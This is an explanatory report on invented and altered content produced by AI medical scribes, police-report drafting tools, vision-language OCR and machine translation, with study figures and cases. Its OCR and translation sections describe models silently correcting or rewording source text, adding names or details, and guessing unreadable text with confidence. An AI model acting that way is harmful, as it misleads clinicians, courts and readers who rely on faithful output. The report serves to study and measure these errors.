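| Claude Opus 5, told to refute | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to refute | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to be lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes can therefore support a headline figure of one in four or of nearly all. Checks by clinicians suggest that the strict count is too low. A physician on the team, who didn't know which findings the models had accepted, upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. Both also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be real errors. However, clinicians may tend to agree when shown a suspected error, and the samples are too small to rule that out. The researchers sell AI evaluation tools, but they used none of their own products here and released their prompts and findings.

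Whether errors are counted per sentence or per note matters as much as the standard. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If hallucinations fell independently, a note of 20 such sentences would have a 26% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁰), which is much closer to one note in three. The study's team also has ties to a vendor.

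### A pilot with real patients

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot that used real rather than simulated consultations, at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them, usually on the day of the visit.

The physicians found omissions in 18% of the notes they rated, hallucinations in 11.5%, and misattributed or wrongly included material in 9.3%. Most errors were minor, and 68% of the notes had no problems. The physicians graded each error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Hallucinations in the two most serious grades appeared in 2.5% of notes, and errors of any type in those grades appeared in 5.3%. These serious errors included a false statement that a patient had diabetes and an instruction,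 not part of the plan, to start aspirin for ankle pain.

If the 5.3% held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 contained a serious error. The physicians were volunteers and most rated fewer notes than the study asked for, so the true figure could be higher or lower. They also relied on their own judgement to rate notes from their own visits, so any invented content they overlooked would not appear in the results.

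### Notes by clinicians and notes by scribes

Clinicians make mistakes in their notes too, so an AI scribe's error rate means little without a comparison with theirs. The largest comparison so far comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes how researchers recorded five standardised primary care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes on them. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

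The clinicians' notes scored higher than the AI scribes' in all five cases. The gap reached 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). The recordings were deliberately difficult. Two visits had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one both people wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The Hospitalist reports that the scribes had particular trouble with the noise and the masks, which suggests that speech recognition errors caused part of the gap.

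The rating scale covers thoroughness, organisation and usefulness as well as accuracy, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a note contains inventions. The scale may also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of emergency department notes in which two raters' scores for the same note hardly correlated (r = 0.07). But disagreement between raters probably does not explain the result, because each note had several raters and the difference went in the same direction in every case. A more important limitation is that the study compared unedited drafts with finished notes, whereas clinics are supposed to use a draft only after a clinician has corrected it.

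A scribe vendor reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits, in a study that Fox and colleagues also cite. Some of that 20% may be legitimate, since physicians can write down things they saw or already knew without saying them aloud.

### The time that scribes save

AI scribes save time, though less than some of their supporters say. Glauser cites an American study of five academic medical centres in which documentation time fell by 16 minutes for every eight hours of patient care, or 80 minutes over 40 hours. Crawford put the saving for Ontario doctors at five to seven hours a week. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* reports no significant reduction in doctors' after-hours record-keeping.

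Physicians often value the tools for other reasons. In another study that Glauser cites, the share with burnout among 263 physicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, told Glauser that using the tool meant making eye contact with patients instead of typing.

Careful review uses up some of the time saved. *For the record*, a review of research on these tools, cites a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

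### Whether review catches inventions

The case for using AI scribes depends on clinicians checking the notes they sign. Britain's medicines regulator does not class a scribe that summarises consultations as a medical device, provided that a clinician reviews the summary. Ontario's guidelines also told doctors to review their notes, but the scribes did not have to make doctors confirm that they had.

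Review removes some errors. *For the record* cites research in which review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Haque corrected a note that gave a patient's country of origin as Iraq instead of Iran, and another that listed no alcoholic drinks a week instead of two.

It is much less clear whether reviewers also catch what the composing model adds. *From authoring to editing* says that review works only if clinicians are good at it and do it, and finds that the published evidence shows neither. In one vendor's study, Fox and colleagues report that clinicians working without assistance found errors in 6.2% of the vendor's AI notes, while a calibrated automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Their experiment with lenient instructions suggests that trivial errors or false alarms could account for part of this gap.

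Data on how much physicians edit the notes are easier to collect but harder to interpret. According to the vendor's figures for 960 notes at Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Some of the unchanged notes may not have needed edits, since the physicians who rated notes found nothing wrong with 68% of those they rated. The differences between physicians are more revealing, with individual averages ranging from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. Specialty and note style may explain some of that range, but the physicians probably did not all check their notes in the same way. The hospital had not yet compared the editing data with the error ratings, so nobody knows whether the notes with serious errors were among those left unchanged.

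How easily a doctor notices an invention probably depends a great deal on its content. A cardiologist will notice advice about chemotherapy. But Fox and colleagues also found notes in which symptoms disturbed a patient's sleep, though sleep had not come up in the consultation. That would be true of many patients, so a doctor reading it after a full clinic might not remember that this one never said it. Omissions may be even harder to notice, because the reader has to think of something that is not on the page.

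Some doctors reduce errors in the draft by changing how they speak. Li repeats important details aloud, and others spell out drug names or give both the brand and the generic name. These habits help the speech recogniser but do little to stop the language model from adding an examination that never took place.

### When the recording is gone

A clinician who doubts a line in a note can check it only if the recording or transcript still exists. Burke and Schellmann reported in 2024 that Nabla, which sold a scribe based on Whisper, erased the original audio for data safety. This is a reasonable precaution because consultations contain very private information. The Ontario audit describes a hospital where an unapproved transcription tool recorded a discussion of patients and automatically sent its notes to current and former staff.

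If the audio is deleted but the transcript is kept, a reader can still find an examination that the language model added to the note, because it won't be in the transcript. But if the recogniser misheard a drug or made up a sentence, the transcript contains the same error, so the note will appear to be correct when the reader compares the two.

If neither the recording nor the transcript survives, the only evidence left is what the clinician and the patient remember. The Davis physicians rated their notes a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the notes more than 21 hours after. Deletion also rules out a later audit. Fox and colleagues could test each finding only because they had a transcript of every consultation. NHS England requires organisations that adopt scribes to audit their documentation continually, which will be difficult for any that keep nothing to compare the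 notes with.

Uncorrected errors can also spread into other documents. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested this by adding synthetic AI content to hospital records from before language models were in use. The additions included possible diagnoses that were intended to be unsupported by the records. Language models then summarised the records. A clinician checked 24 pairs of summaries and found 10 in which the added diagnosis had passed into the summary, each time as a possibility. The same clinician judged only 14 of the 24 additions to be truly unsupported, which weakens the result. Still, a doctor reading such a summary cannot easily tell that the suggestion came from software.

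### Police reports from body-camera recordings

Police departments use similar tools to draft incident reports. Draft One, from the police equipment company Axon, uses the audio from an officer's body camera. Fortune (2024) reported that Axon also tried having software describe the video but found the technology wasn't ready. Code Four, a newer competitor, uses both audio and video.

Police departments have set very different limits on Draft One. In 2024, Oklahoma City did not allow it for arrests, felonies or violent crimes, while Lafayette, Indiana, let all its officers use it for any case. Officers in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that it worked poorly in the noisy downtown bar district.

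In the best-known error, Sergeant Rick Keel of the Heber City police in Utah told FOX 13 that a draft report had described an officer turning into a frog (*How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*). The department was testing the Code Four software in December 2025, and it had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeated the account and credited it to FOX 13.

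An earlier version of the frog story differs in almost every detail. According to The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, told it to the city council in late October, before FOX 13's report. Sever had heard it from a son-in-law in the West Jordan police, and in his version the film was "Harry Potter". There may have been two incidents, but it seems more likely that one story changed as people repeated it. None of the three outlets reproduces the draft. It is reasonable to believe that film dialogue entered a police draft somewhere in Utah, but where this happened and which software wrote the draft are less certain.

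If the account is broadly right, the recogniser may have worked correctly, since the dialogue was real sound that an accurate transcript would include. The error came when the software wrote the narrative and treated words from a television as events at the scene. Dialogue from a more ordinary film could do more damage, because a threat or a mention of a gun would not look out of place in a police report.

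The companies and departments rely on officers to correct the drafts. Draft One inserts prompts for missing details, such as a suspect's appearance, and the officer must fill in or delete each prompt before continuing. An optional setting also adds obvious errors that the officer must find. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, considered this setting essential. After a 90-day trial, it decided not to buy Draft One, partly because the checking reduced the time saved. Heber City had the setting turned off, and Sever had not known it existed. Keel reported saving six to eight hours a week with Code Four.

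Police reports are easier to check than clinical notes whose recordings are gone, because lawyers can compare them with the body-camera footage. But Draft One does not keep its original draft, so a court cannot compare the software's wording with the officer's. Its log records who used the tool, when, and on what evidence. By default, the report ends with a statement that Draft One generated it and that the officer has reviewed it. Departments can change or remove this statement unless state law requires disclosure.

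Footage also cannot show what the officer remembers. David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, told The Park Record that people tend to absorb another person's observations into their own memory when they compare notes, and that an AI draft could have the same effect. An officer might then testify in good faith to something that came only from the software. Sever expects supervisors and records staff to catch faulty reports. They would notice a report that said an officer had turned into a frog, but they were not at the scene and could easily miss an ordinary line of television dialogue included in a report.

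## Document scanning that rewrites the text on the page

In July 2013 David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office machine. In the scan, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres, while a much larger room next to it was labelled as 14. Kriesel had switched off OCR, so the machine should only have saved a picture of the page. His article *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* attributes the error to the way the machine compressed that picture.

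To save space, the software cut the image into small patches and grouped those that looked alike. It stored one patch from each group and used it in place of the others. If a small 6 was grouped with 8s, the file showed a sharp 8. In a table of costs, 65 became 85, and the error was noticed because such tables usually list figures in ascending order. JBIG2, the image format involved, also allows a lossless method, which stores the differences between each patch and its replacement. The Xerox software apparently left that step out.

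Xerox's support staff had not heard of the problem. A vice-president then told Kriesel that the company knew its "normal" compression setting could substitute characters, and Xerox advised customers to use the factory setting, "higher". Kriesel reproduced the errors at that setting too. By 12 August Xerox had confirmed an eight-year-old bug that required patching hundreds of thousands of machines. The company clarified that the fault affected scans, not photocopies, according to a correction in HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel*. In 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archival use.

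The wrong digits came from elsewhere on the same page, since these scanners had no language model or training data. But their errors resembled those of newer tools, because the scanners replaced a legible character with a different one that looked just as good. A vision-language model can draw replacements from what it has learned about a language, so they usually also fit the sentence.

### Pages with deliberate misspellings

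Ordinary documents are a poor test for silent rewriting because a tool that corrects mistakes and a tool that copies them produce the same transcript when a page has no mistakes. Lee and colleagues therefore built FaithC4, a set of 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They took text from the web, altered about 5% of the characters and rendered each page in fully legible 9-point type. A correct transcript had to reproduce the altered text.

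Words were altered in three ways. Scrambling shuffled a word's inner letters, turning "standard" into "sdanartd". Visual substitution replaced letters with similar-looking ones ("stsndord"), and random substitution replaced them with arbitrary ones ("xkpmewqi"). Chinese has no spaces between words, so only the two kinds of substitution were used for it.

Lee and colleagues ran 15 systems on the altered pages and clean versions of them, and measured how much the alterations raised the word error rate. In English, it rose by less than 0.8 percentage points for the two older OCR engines, by up to 3.4 points for five VLMs specialised in OCR, and by up to 6.9 points for eight general-purpose VLMs. The table shows some of the results for scrambled English words.

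| System | Type | Rise in word error rate (points) | Restored spellings, as a share of errors on scrambled words | Word errors on a clean page | Errors on untouched words, on a page with scrambled ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | Older OCR | 0.12 | 0% | 0.57% | 0.68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General VLM | 0.13 | 0% | 0.35% | 0.41% |
| Tesseract | Older OCR | 0.17 | 0% | 0.40% | 0.57% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR VLM | 0.61 | 16.2% | 0.37% | 0.93% |
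| GPT-5.4-mini | General VLM | 1.94 | 24.0% | 0.73% | 2.45% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General VLM | 3.31 | 31.3% | 0.40% | 2.93% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR VLM | 3.42 | 58.6% | 0.42% | 3.76% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General VLM | 6.90 | 46.4% | 1.34% | 7.89% |

The 58.6% for olmOCR-2 is a share of the words it got wrong. Lee and colleagues describe such figures as shares of all the scrambled words, but the categories they add up leave out words that the model copied correctly. By their own count, olmOCR-2 got only 4.8% of the scrambled words wrong, so it restored the original spelling of nearly 3% of them, or about one word per page.

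The larger effect was on words nobody had altered. An average English page had about 44 scrambled words and 555 untouched ones. At its measured error rates, olmOCR-2 would make about two errors among the scrambled words and 21 among the rest, compared with two or three on a whole clean page. The measure counts missing words as well as wrong ones, so some of the increase may be skipped text. Even so, a handful of typos can evidently make a VLM less reliable on the sentences around them, and someone who checks only the misspelled words would miss most of the errors.

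The differences between the three types of system are less clear in the other languages. Lee and colleagues report the same order in all three languages, but on Chinese pages Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model, did slightly better with altered text than with clean text, while Tesseract did slightly worse. Older OCR also makes too many errors on some scripts to be a good alternative. On clean Korean pages, Tesseract got 40% of the words wrong, compared with 4% for olmOCR-2.

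### How a misspelling gets lost inside the model

A model might restore an altered word to its original spelling because it never encoded the alteration, or because later processing overrode that information. Lee and colleagues investigated this in Qwen3-VL-4B, which processes its input in 36 successive layers. They highlighted one word on each page in yellow, either intact or altered, and asked the model what the word was. They compared the model's internal values for the two versions at every fourth layer and at the last one.

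The values were almost identical through layer 12. They diverged from layer 16 onward, most for random letters and least for scrambled words. The model also gave more weight to the highlighted part of the image when the word was scrambled, about twice as much in one early layer and one late layer, which suggests it detected something unusual.

A misspelling was more likely to survive the more the values had changed by the last layer. The model restored 20 of about 400 scrambled words, 19 of them in the quarter whose values had changed least and none in the half whose values had changed most. It restored 8% to 10% of words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. It never restored a word made of random letters, since these do not resemble any real word. This is a correlation based on 20 cases in one small model, but it fits the earlier account of the prior, which can override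 a misspelling only if the misspelling still looks like a likely word.

Karamolegkou and colleagues studied the same problem by comparing the probability of each token in a transcript with and without the page image. When olmOCR-2 replaced a Greek word with another real word, the image had barely affected the choice. Its measured contribution was 0.17 for these errors, compared with 1.40 when the model confused two letters. For Qwen3-VL-8B the pattern was reversed, at 1.97 for wrong words and 1.30 for confused letters, so the image had made the wrong words more likely.

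The difference affects which remedies work. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried a decoding method that penalises tokens the model would also have written without the image. It lowered the median character error rate of two Qwen models by 1.1 and 1.7 percentage points but did not reliably help olmOCR-2, the model that seemed to need it most. A simpler method, allowing only Greek letters and punctuation in the output, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's median error rate from about 7% to 69%.

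Ancient Greek also helps test whether a weak prior can do damage, since models have seen far less of it than English. Scrambling the letters on clearly rendered Greek pages raised the character error rate from 1% to 4% for Kraken, an older engine trained for these editions, from 2% to 39% for DeepSeek-OCR, and from 14% to 82% for Qwen3-VL-2B. According to the study, some of this increase may come from trouble with unfamiliar letter sequences, in which case the models were failing to read the words rather than correcting them.

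### Gemini and the case against inevitability

Gemini 3 Flash's result in FaithC4 is the most informative because it shows that a generative model can perform OCR without rewriting the text. The model is a general-purpose VLM and presumably has a strong prior for English, yet it restored no scrambled words. Its word error rate on altered English pages rose by at most 0.23 points, compared with maximum increases of 0.45 and 0.72 points for the older engines.

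It is less clear what Google did differently. Size alone probably does not explain it, because Lee and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters was about as sensitive to scrambled words as one with 4 billion. Reasoning, the intermediate text that some models generate before they answer, may be another explanation. Source Library, a digital library of historical books, found in April 2026 that Gemini 3 Flash generated about 7,700 tokens of reasoning for a page by default. Lee and colleagues switched on reasoning for two Qwen models and saw little benefit, but neither model generated any reasoning, so the idea remains untested.

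Gemini also made errors. Its error rate rose by 1.3 to 2.1 points on altered Korean pages, and a later version made a few corrections of its own when tested on a real document.

### Nine conversions of a public inquiry report

The DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible publishing, ran that test on the 317-page report of a Canadian public inquiry into a mass shooting in Nova Scotia in April 2020. The original text contains a few typos, many names, and passages in French and Mi'kmaq. Its write-up, *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, compares nine conversions of the report, two of them by Gemini Flash 3.5 with different instructions.

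The consortium compared Gemini's transcript with the PDF's text layer, the hidden text that lets people search and copy a document, and found that 3.34% of about 70,000 words differed. When the researchers checked the printed pages, they found that most of the errors were in the text layer. It contained "COvID-19", "SUv" and "MassCasualtyCommission", and hundreds of words still had a hyphen from the end of a line. Gemini got these right because it worked from the image of the page.

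The faults the consortium lists account for about 660 of the roughly 2,300 differences that 3.34% implies, so its breakdown is incomplete. The finding still matters to blind readers because screen readers read the text layer aloud, so anyone listening to the original PDF hears errors that don't appear on the visible page.

Four real changes by Gemini remained. It corrected "theme" to "them" in "enable theme to provide" and "came" to "come" in "would came back", respelled a Mi'kmaq proper noun, and changed the surname "Mae" to "Mac". The consortium then added an instruction to transcribe "character for character" and not to correct even obvious mistakes. The instruction still allowed Gemini to remove page headers and rejoin words split at the end of a line. Gemini made zero to two changes in each of five new runs.

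| Tool | Runs | Changes to the printed text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3.5, with the verbatim instruction | 5 | None to two per run |
| Marker | 7 | The same seven rewrites in every run, plus misread letters in some |
| Mistral OCR | 5 | "Portapique" became "Portuguese" three to five times in every run |
| Equalify Reflow | 5 | About 260 changes to quotation marks in every run, and up to three paraphrases |
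| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | 5 | Eight to twelve errors per run, including "disserved" to "dissolved" and "11:30" to ":30" |
| ABBYY FineReader 14 (older OCR) | 1 | Seven misread accents or special letters, and only one after the testers enabled French |
| MuPDF (copies the text layer) | 1 | None of its own, but all the faults of the text layer |

All the tools with a language model changed very little of the text, and most would score as nearly perfect on a count of wrong words. But a few of the changes were serious. Mistral altered the name of Portapique, the community where the shooting began, so a search for it would miss several passages. Four of Marker's seven rewrites corrected real typos. Another changed a denturist, who makes and fits dentures, into a dentist, and another respelled the first name Michaella.

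Equalify Reflow departed furthest from transcription. It has Claude compare each page's text with an image of the page and edit it. In different runs, Claude changed "reading about the shootings" to "hearing", "firehall" to "firehouse" and "Highway 4" to "Highway 2". In one run it replaced a dash with the verb "frames", which the original report never used. The new sentence reads naturally, so a reader has no reason to suspect a change.

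The verbatim instruction probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The consortium ran the original instruction only once, and Gemini's changes vary from run to run. Two of the five changes that remained under the new instruction altered the spelling of Mi'kmaq proper nouns, although the consortium concludes that no names changed. The comparison also left out tables and short paragraphs, where many of a report's figures would be.

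In a larger test, Lee and colleagues told two Qwen models that a page might contain typos and that they should not fix them. This removed roughly 30% to 50% of the extra errors on altered pages, but Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. In the Uruguayan archive test, Gardella and colleagues also used a prompt that ruled out changes to the original spelling. The most accurate model left the misspelling "permamentes" alone but still corrected "avejas" to "abejas" (bees). Such instructions make corrections less common but don't guarantee that a model will keep the original spelling.

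### Text that is missing or unreadable

FaithC4 tests only legible text. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KIE-HVQA, a benchmark that tests how models handle text that is hard or impossible to read. It has 400 questions about receipts, identity cards and similar documents, with some characters deliberately blurred or hidden. Under its rules, a model should transcribe a letter that a person could still make out and leave a space for one that is completely hidden. If the "ti" in "Beautiful" is covered, the correct output is "Beau" and "ful" with a gap between them, even though the word is easy to guess.

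GPT-4o scored 30 out of 100 for similarity and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35, while a small model that He and colleagues had trained to leave gaps scored 58. These scores are a limited measure of invention. GPT-4o scored 23 on the perfectly clear characters and 36 on the unclear ones, which suggests that damage to the page was not the main difficulty. The models probably also lost points for not following the required answer format, and they are old by now.

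Comparing the same document before and after damage gives better evidence that VLMs fill gaps. *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,671 pairs of images. Every model tested reported content that the damage had removed or obscured, and the models did this more often for numbers than for words. Invented numbers are also harder to spot, because a wrong amount on an invoice looks like any other amount, whereas a reader can often tell that an invented word is out of place.

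Gardella and colleagues found natural examples in the Uruguayan files. They told their models to write "[ilegible]" for unreadable text and not to invent anything. Given a patch of microfilm with no recoverable text, most of the VLMs they show still wrote plausible words. Different models wrote different words, which suggests that the words came from the models' priors. The models also added people to clearly legible lists of names and replaced legible names and countries with others. The study presents these as examples and does not count them, so it doesn't show how common they are.

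Handwriting can produce a more extreme failure. Source Library gave a page of a Hebrew manuscript on magic to several Gemini models. Flash Lite returned almost 16,000 characters, most of them a repeated phrase about a great and hidden secret, while Flash returned about 600. Flash Lite's output was identical in every run, so it was consistent but inaccurate. Switching on reasoning cut its output to 573 characters.

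Source Library's results don't establish its claim that reasoning is the cure. Flash's transcript of the page describes a disc of pure silver, while the transcript by Gemini Pro with reasoning describes a clay vessel and a piece of lead. At least one of them must be largely wrong, and the library had no correct transcript to compare them with. Reasoning stopped the endless repetition, which is easy to spot, but the short, sensible text that replaced it may also be invented.

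Newer models are better at recognising when they cannot read something, at least in simple cases. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, printed random five-character codes at various sizes and showed them to seven recent models. When a code was far too small to read, no model read it correctly, and each claimed to have read it at most 14% of the time.

Vohra and Xu also asked multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs. They focused on questions that a model answered correctly from enlarged sections of a photo but incorrectly from the whole photo, which suggests that the detail had been lost. Claude and Gemini models reported in about half of these cases that they could not tell. But the two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% and 48% of them, compared with 5% and 9% for the two Claude models. Vohra and Xu think the type of question explains much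 of the contrast with the codes, since a multiple-choice question, unlike a random code, always offers something plausible to guess. A half-legible surname or date is probably closer to the multiple-choice question.

The study also shows that a model can fail to read a page that its owner can read. Online services often shrink large images before the model processes them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read half of the codes on a small image when the letters were 4.2 pixels high, but on an image 8,000 pixels wide the letters had to be 12 pixels high. Someone who uploads a high-resolution scan of a newspaper page or a building plan may therefore give the model much less detail than they can see. Uploading the page in sections avoids most of the loss.

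### Uses that need literal text and uses that gain from correction

Literal text matters most where the exact wording is evidence. A court may have to decide what a misworded clause means, and it won't see the problem if the transcript has corrected the wording. Investigators use the Uruguayan archive to identify victims of the dictatorship and reconstruct what the state did. If a transcript adds a name to a list of prisoners or swaps one name for another, the character error rate hardly changes, but the transcript now contains a false statement about a real person. For work like this, Lee and colleagues recommend older OCR or a carefully chosen OCR-specialised model. Older engines make many more errors on worn pages, though, so an archive may do better to use a VLM for searching and check the image before relying on any name or date.

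Names, amounts and reference numbers need literal transcription even in otherwise informal documents, because they are hard to infer from the surrounding text. Lee and colleagues compared ways of extracting ten-character product codes from 150 real business documents, using a score that penalises both missed and wrong codes. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 35% when it extracted the codes directly from the page images. When docTR transcribed the pages first and a language model then picked out the codes, the score was 96%. The second method had an advantage because its language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is much stronger than a four-billion-parameter VLM. But another model of that size, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 94% directly from the images, so here too the choice of model mattered greatly.

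Correction is useful when the reader wants the meaning and the alternative is no text. Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, trained a vision-language model to read blurred labels and signs, partly for smart glasses that could help people with impaired vision. They tested it on frames from phone videos filmed while walking backwards until the text was tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right words and penalises adding wrong ones, the smaller version of Hawkeye scored 0.73, while two older engines, EasyOCR and Tesseract, scored 0.30 and 0.16.

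Hawkeye still inserts a lot of text. The smaller version added 0.8 words for every word on the object, and the larger one added 0.6. Both figures are less than half those of the models Tang and Shin started from. Hawkeye's training may also have encouraged some guessing. Each blurred frame was paired with the full text from the sharp first frame, so training could reward the model for producing words that were no longer visible.

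This is a good trade-off for someone trying to find the right packet in a kitchen cupboard. Tang and Shin give the example of a medicine bottle on which the model recognises the word "Dosage" even though two of its letters are blurred. The rest of the label makes that word almost certain, but it provides much less evidence about the number printed after it. If a model fills in the number in the same way, the user gets no sign that it was a guess.

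## Translations that add to or depart from the source

A transcript can be checked word by word against a recording, but a translation shares almost no words with its source. Translators also have to add some words and drop others, because languages leave different things unsaid. A reader therefore has to compare meanings to find invented content. Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Translation in the Hands of Many* that many users of machine translation cannot do this because they do not know one of the two languages.

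*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) gives examples of acceptable additions in machine translations into Italian. "Al's was around the corner" became "il negozio di Al era dietro l'angolo" ("Al's shop was around the corner"). "A&E", the British term for a hospital emergency department, became "pronto soccorso", which Italians would understand. Human translators also do this and call it explicitation, which means stating what readers of the original would have understood without being told.

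A Dutch translation in the same study is harder to defend. The English sentence was about "the acceleration of its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the language model replaced "its" with "North Korea's". A reader cannot tell from the sentence alone which country is meant. The change is harmless if the previous sentence named North Korea, but if it named Iran, the translation attributes the program to the wrong country. The model presumably added North Korea because its training data most often linked such programs to that country.

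Two names for the same thing can also differ in meaning. In February 2025 an employee of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, noticed that its automatic Chinese subtitles called the Senkaku Islands the "Diaoyu Islands". Japan controls the islands and China claims them. NHK ended the automatic subtitles in all nine languages, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Diaoyu is the usual Chinese name and a translator in Beijing would have chosen it, although the OECD's *NHK Halts AI-Driven Multilingual Subtitles Over Translation Error* (2025) treats it as a mistake. It was wrong for NHK because it implied that the islands belong to China.

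### Omissions, additions and detached output

*HalOmi*, by Dale, Voita and colleagues, defines an omission as a translation that leaves out some of the information in the input. An addition contains information that the source does not. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) distinguishes fully detached output, none of which the source supports, from strongly detached output, a significant part of which it does not support.

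Large language models can also fail to follow the instruction to translate. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba and Tianjin University, therefore counts untranslated text and text in the wrong language as hallucinations. The examples in the table come from this study and from Vasileva and Sim.

| Failure | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | German for "These are the following points:" | "These are:" |
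| Addition | "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs", to be translated into Chinese | A Chinese sentence in which the speaker bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site |
| Detached output | An unrelated German sentence | "The staff were very friendly and helpful" |
| Wrong language | "Small arms" and two dates, to be translated into Japanese | Chinese |
| No translation | "me: tbh i liked you blah blah blah", to be translated into Chinese | "Honestly, I liked you. Blah blah blah." |
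| Repetition | A sentence about a hotel, to be translated into Chinese | A correct translation, then one character over and over |

A translator could defend "bought" for "got" in the Tmall example, but not the name of the shop.

Chatbots sometimes produce comments about the text they are asked to translate. Asked to translate a complaint containing a swear word, one model returned an apology and an offer to translate a politer version. Asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, another returned an explanation that a fraction needs no translation. These comments are easy to spot if somebody reads the output before using it.

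### From unrelated sentences to single words

Before neural networks, statistical systems assembled translations largely from short phrases, and the results were often visibly clumsy. In *When Good MT Goes Bad*, Martindale compared such systems with early neural ones and found that the neural systems consistently produced "fluent but not adequate" translations more often. These read well but did not convey what the source meant. Improving a system's overall quality, for example by adapting it to the subject of the texts, reduced these errors.

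At worst, early neural systems produced fluent sentences that had nothing to do with the input. For *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022), professional translators labelled 3,415 translations from German into English and judged 323 to be hallucinations. Vasileva and Sim later found "The staff were very friendly and helpful" 104 times in this collection, attached to unrelated sources. They suspect a problem with the data, but the 2022 study presents the sentences as a model's own output, and the pattern resembles the stock phrases that Whisper produces when given silence. A system trained partly on hotel reviews could have learned to produce this sentence by default.

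*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) mainly tested M2M, a family of openly available multilingual neural systems. Hallucination was worse for languages with little training data, and the rate was well above 10% for some language pairs.

Translation has since been moving to large language models. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) warn in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* that these models are more likely to hallucinate than the older neural systems. According to Slator's *How Apple Wants to Fix Hallucinations in AI Translation*, the researchers found that quotation marks, web addresses and words in capital letters in the source make hallucination more likely.

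The additions can now be as small as one word. Vasileva and Sim found that language models translating text in 2023 had described a sea view as "mozzafiato" (breathtaking) and a large colour screen as bright, when the source said neither. Both additions fit their sentences well, but in an advertisement they would be claims that the seller never made.

Software has trouble finding such small additions. Vasileva and Sim used a program that matches the words of a translation to words in the source, and flagged any two or more consecutive words without a match. They tested it on 197 translations from English into Italian, 22 of which contained a small addition. The program found 17 of the 22 additions but also raised 59 false alarms. One came from "avranno a disposizione", three Italian words for the English "get". Only three of the false alarms were explicitation, and most of the others came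 from faulty matching or ordinary differences in phrasing. A model that scores translation quality raised no false alarms on the same texts, but it found only four of the additions.

### The Alibaba test set

Older test sets reveal little about current models. Wu and colleagues found that leading language models hallucinated on close to 0% of their examples. Most of these sets were built from sentences that earlier neural systems got wrong, and a sentence that one model gets wrong may be easy for another.

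Wu and colleagues therefore collected new failures. They took 370,000 English texts for each of 11 target languages, about 4 million in total, and had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max translate all of them. Three other models checked the roughly 16 million translations. Professional linguists reviewed those that at least two of the three flagged and confirmed 5,435 hallucinations.

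The count works out to about one translation in 3,000. The true rate must be somewhat higher, because the checking models will have missed some cases. The count also leaves out omissions, minor additions and ordinary mistranslations.

The rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for texts of fewer than 50 characters. It was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters, then rose again with length. Wu and colleagues suggest that very short texts give a model too little context and that models lose track of details in long ones.

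The target language mattered even more. The linguists confirmed 1,025 hallucinations in Portuguese, about one in every 1,400 translations, and 51 in Chinese, about one in every 29,000. The models' tendency to write Spanish when asked for Portuguese may explain part of the gap. They also tended to write Chinese when asked for Japanese, which uses many of the same characters.

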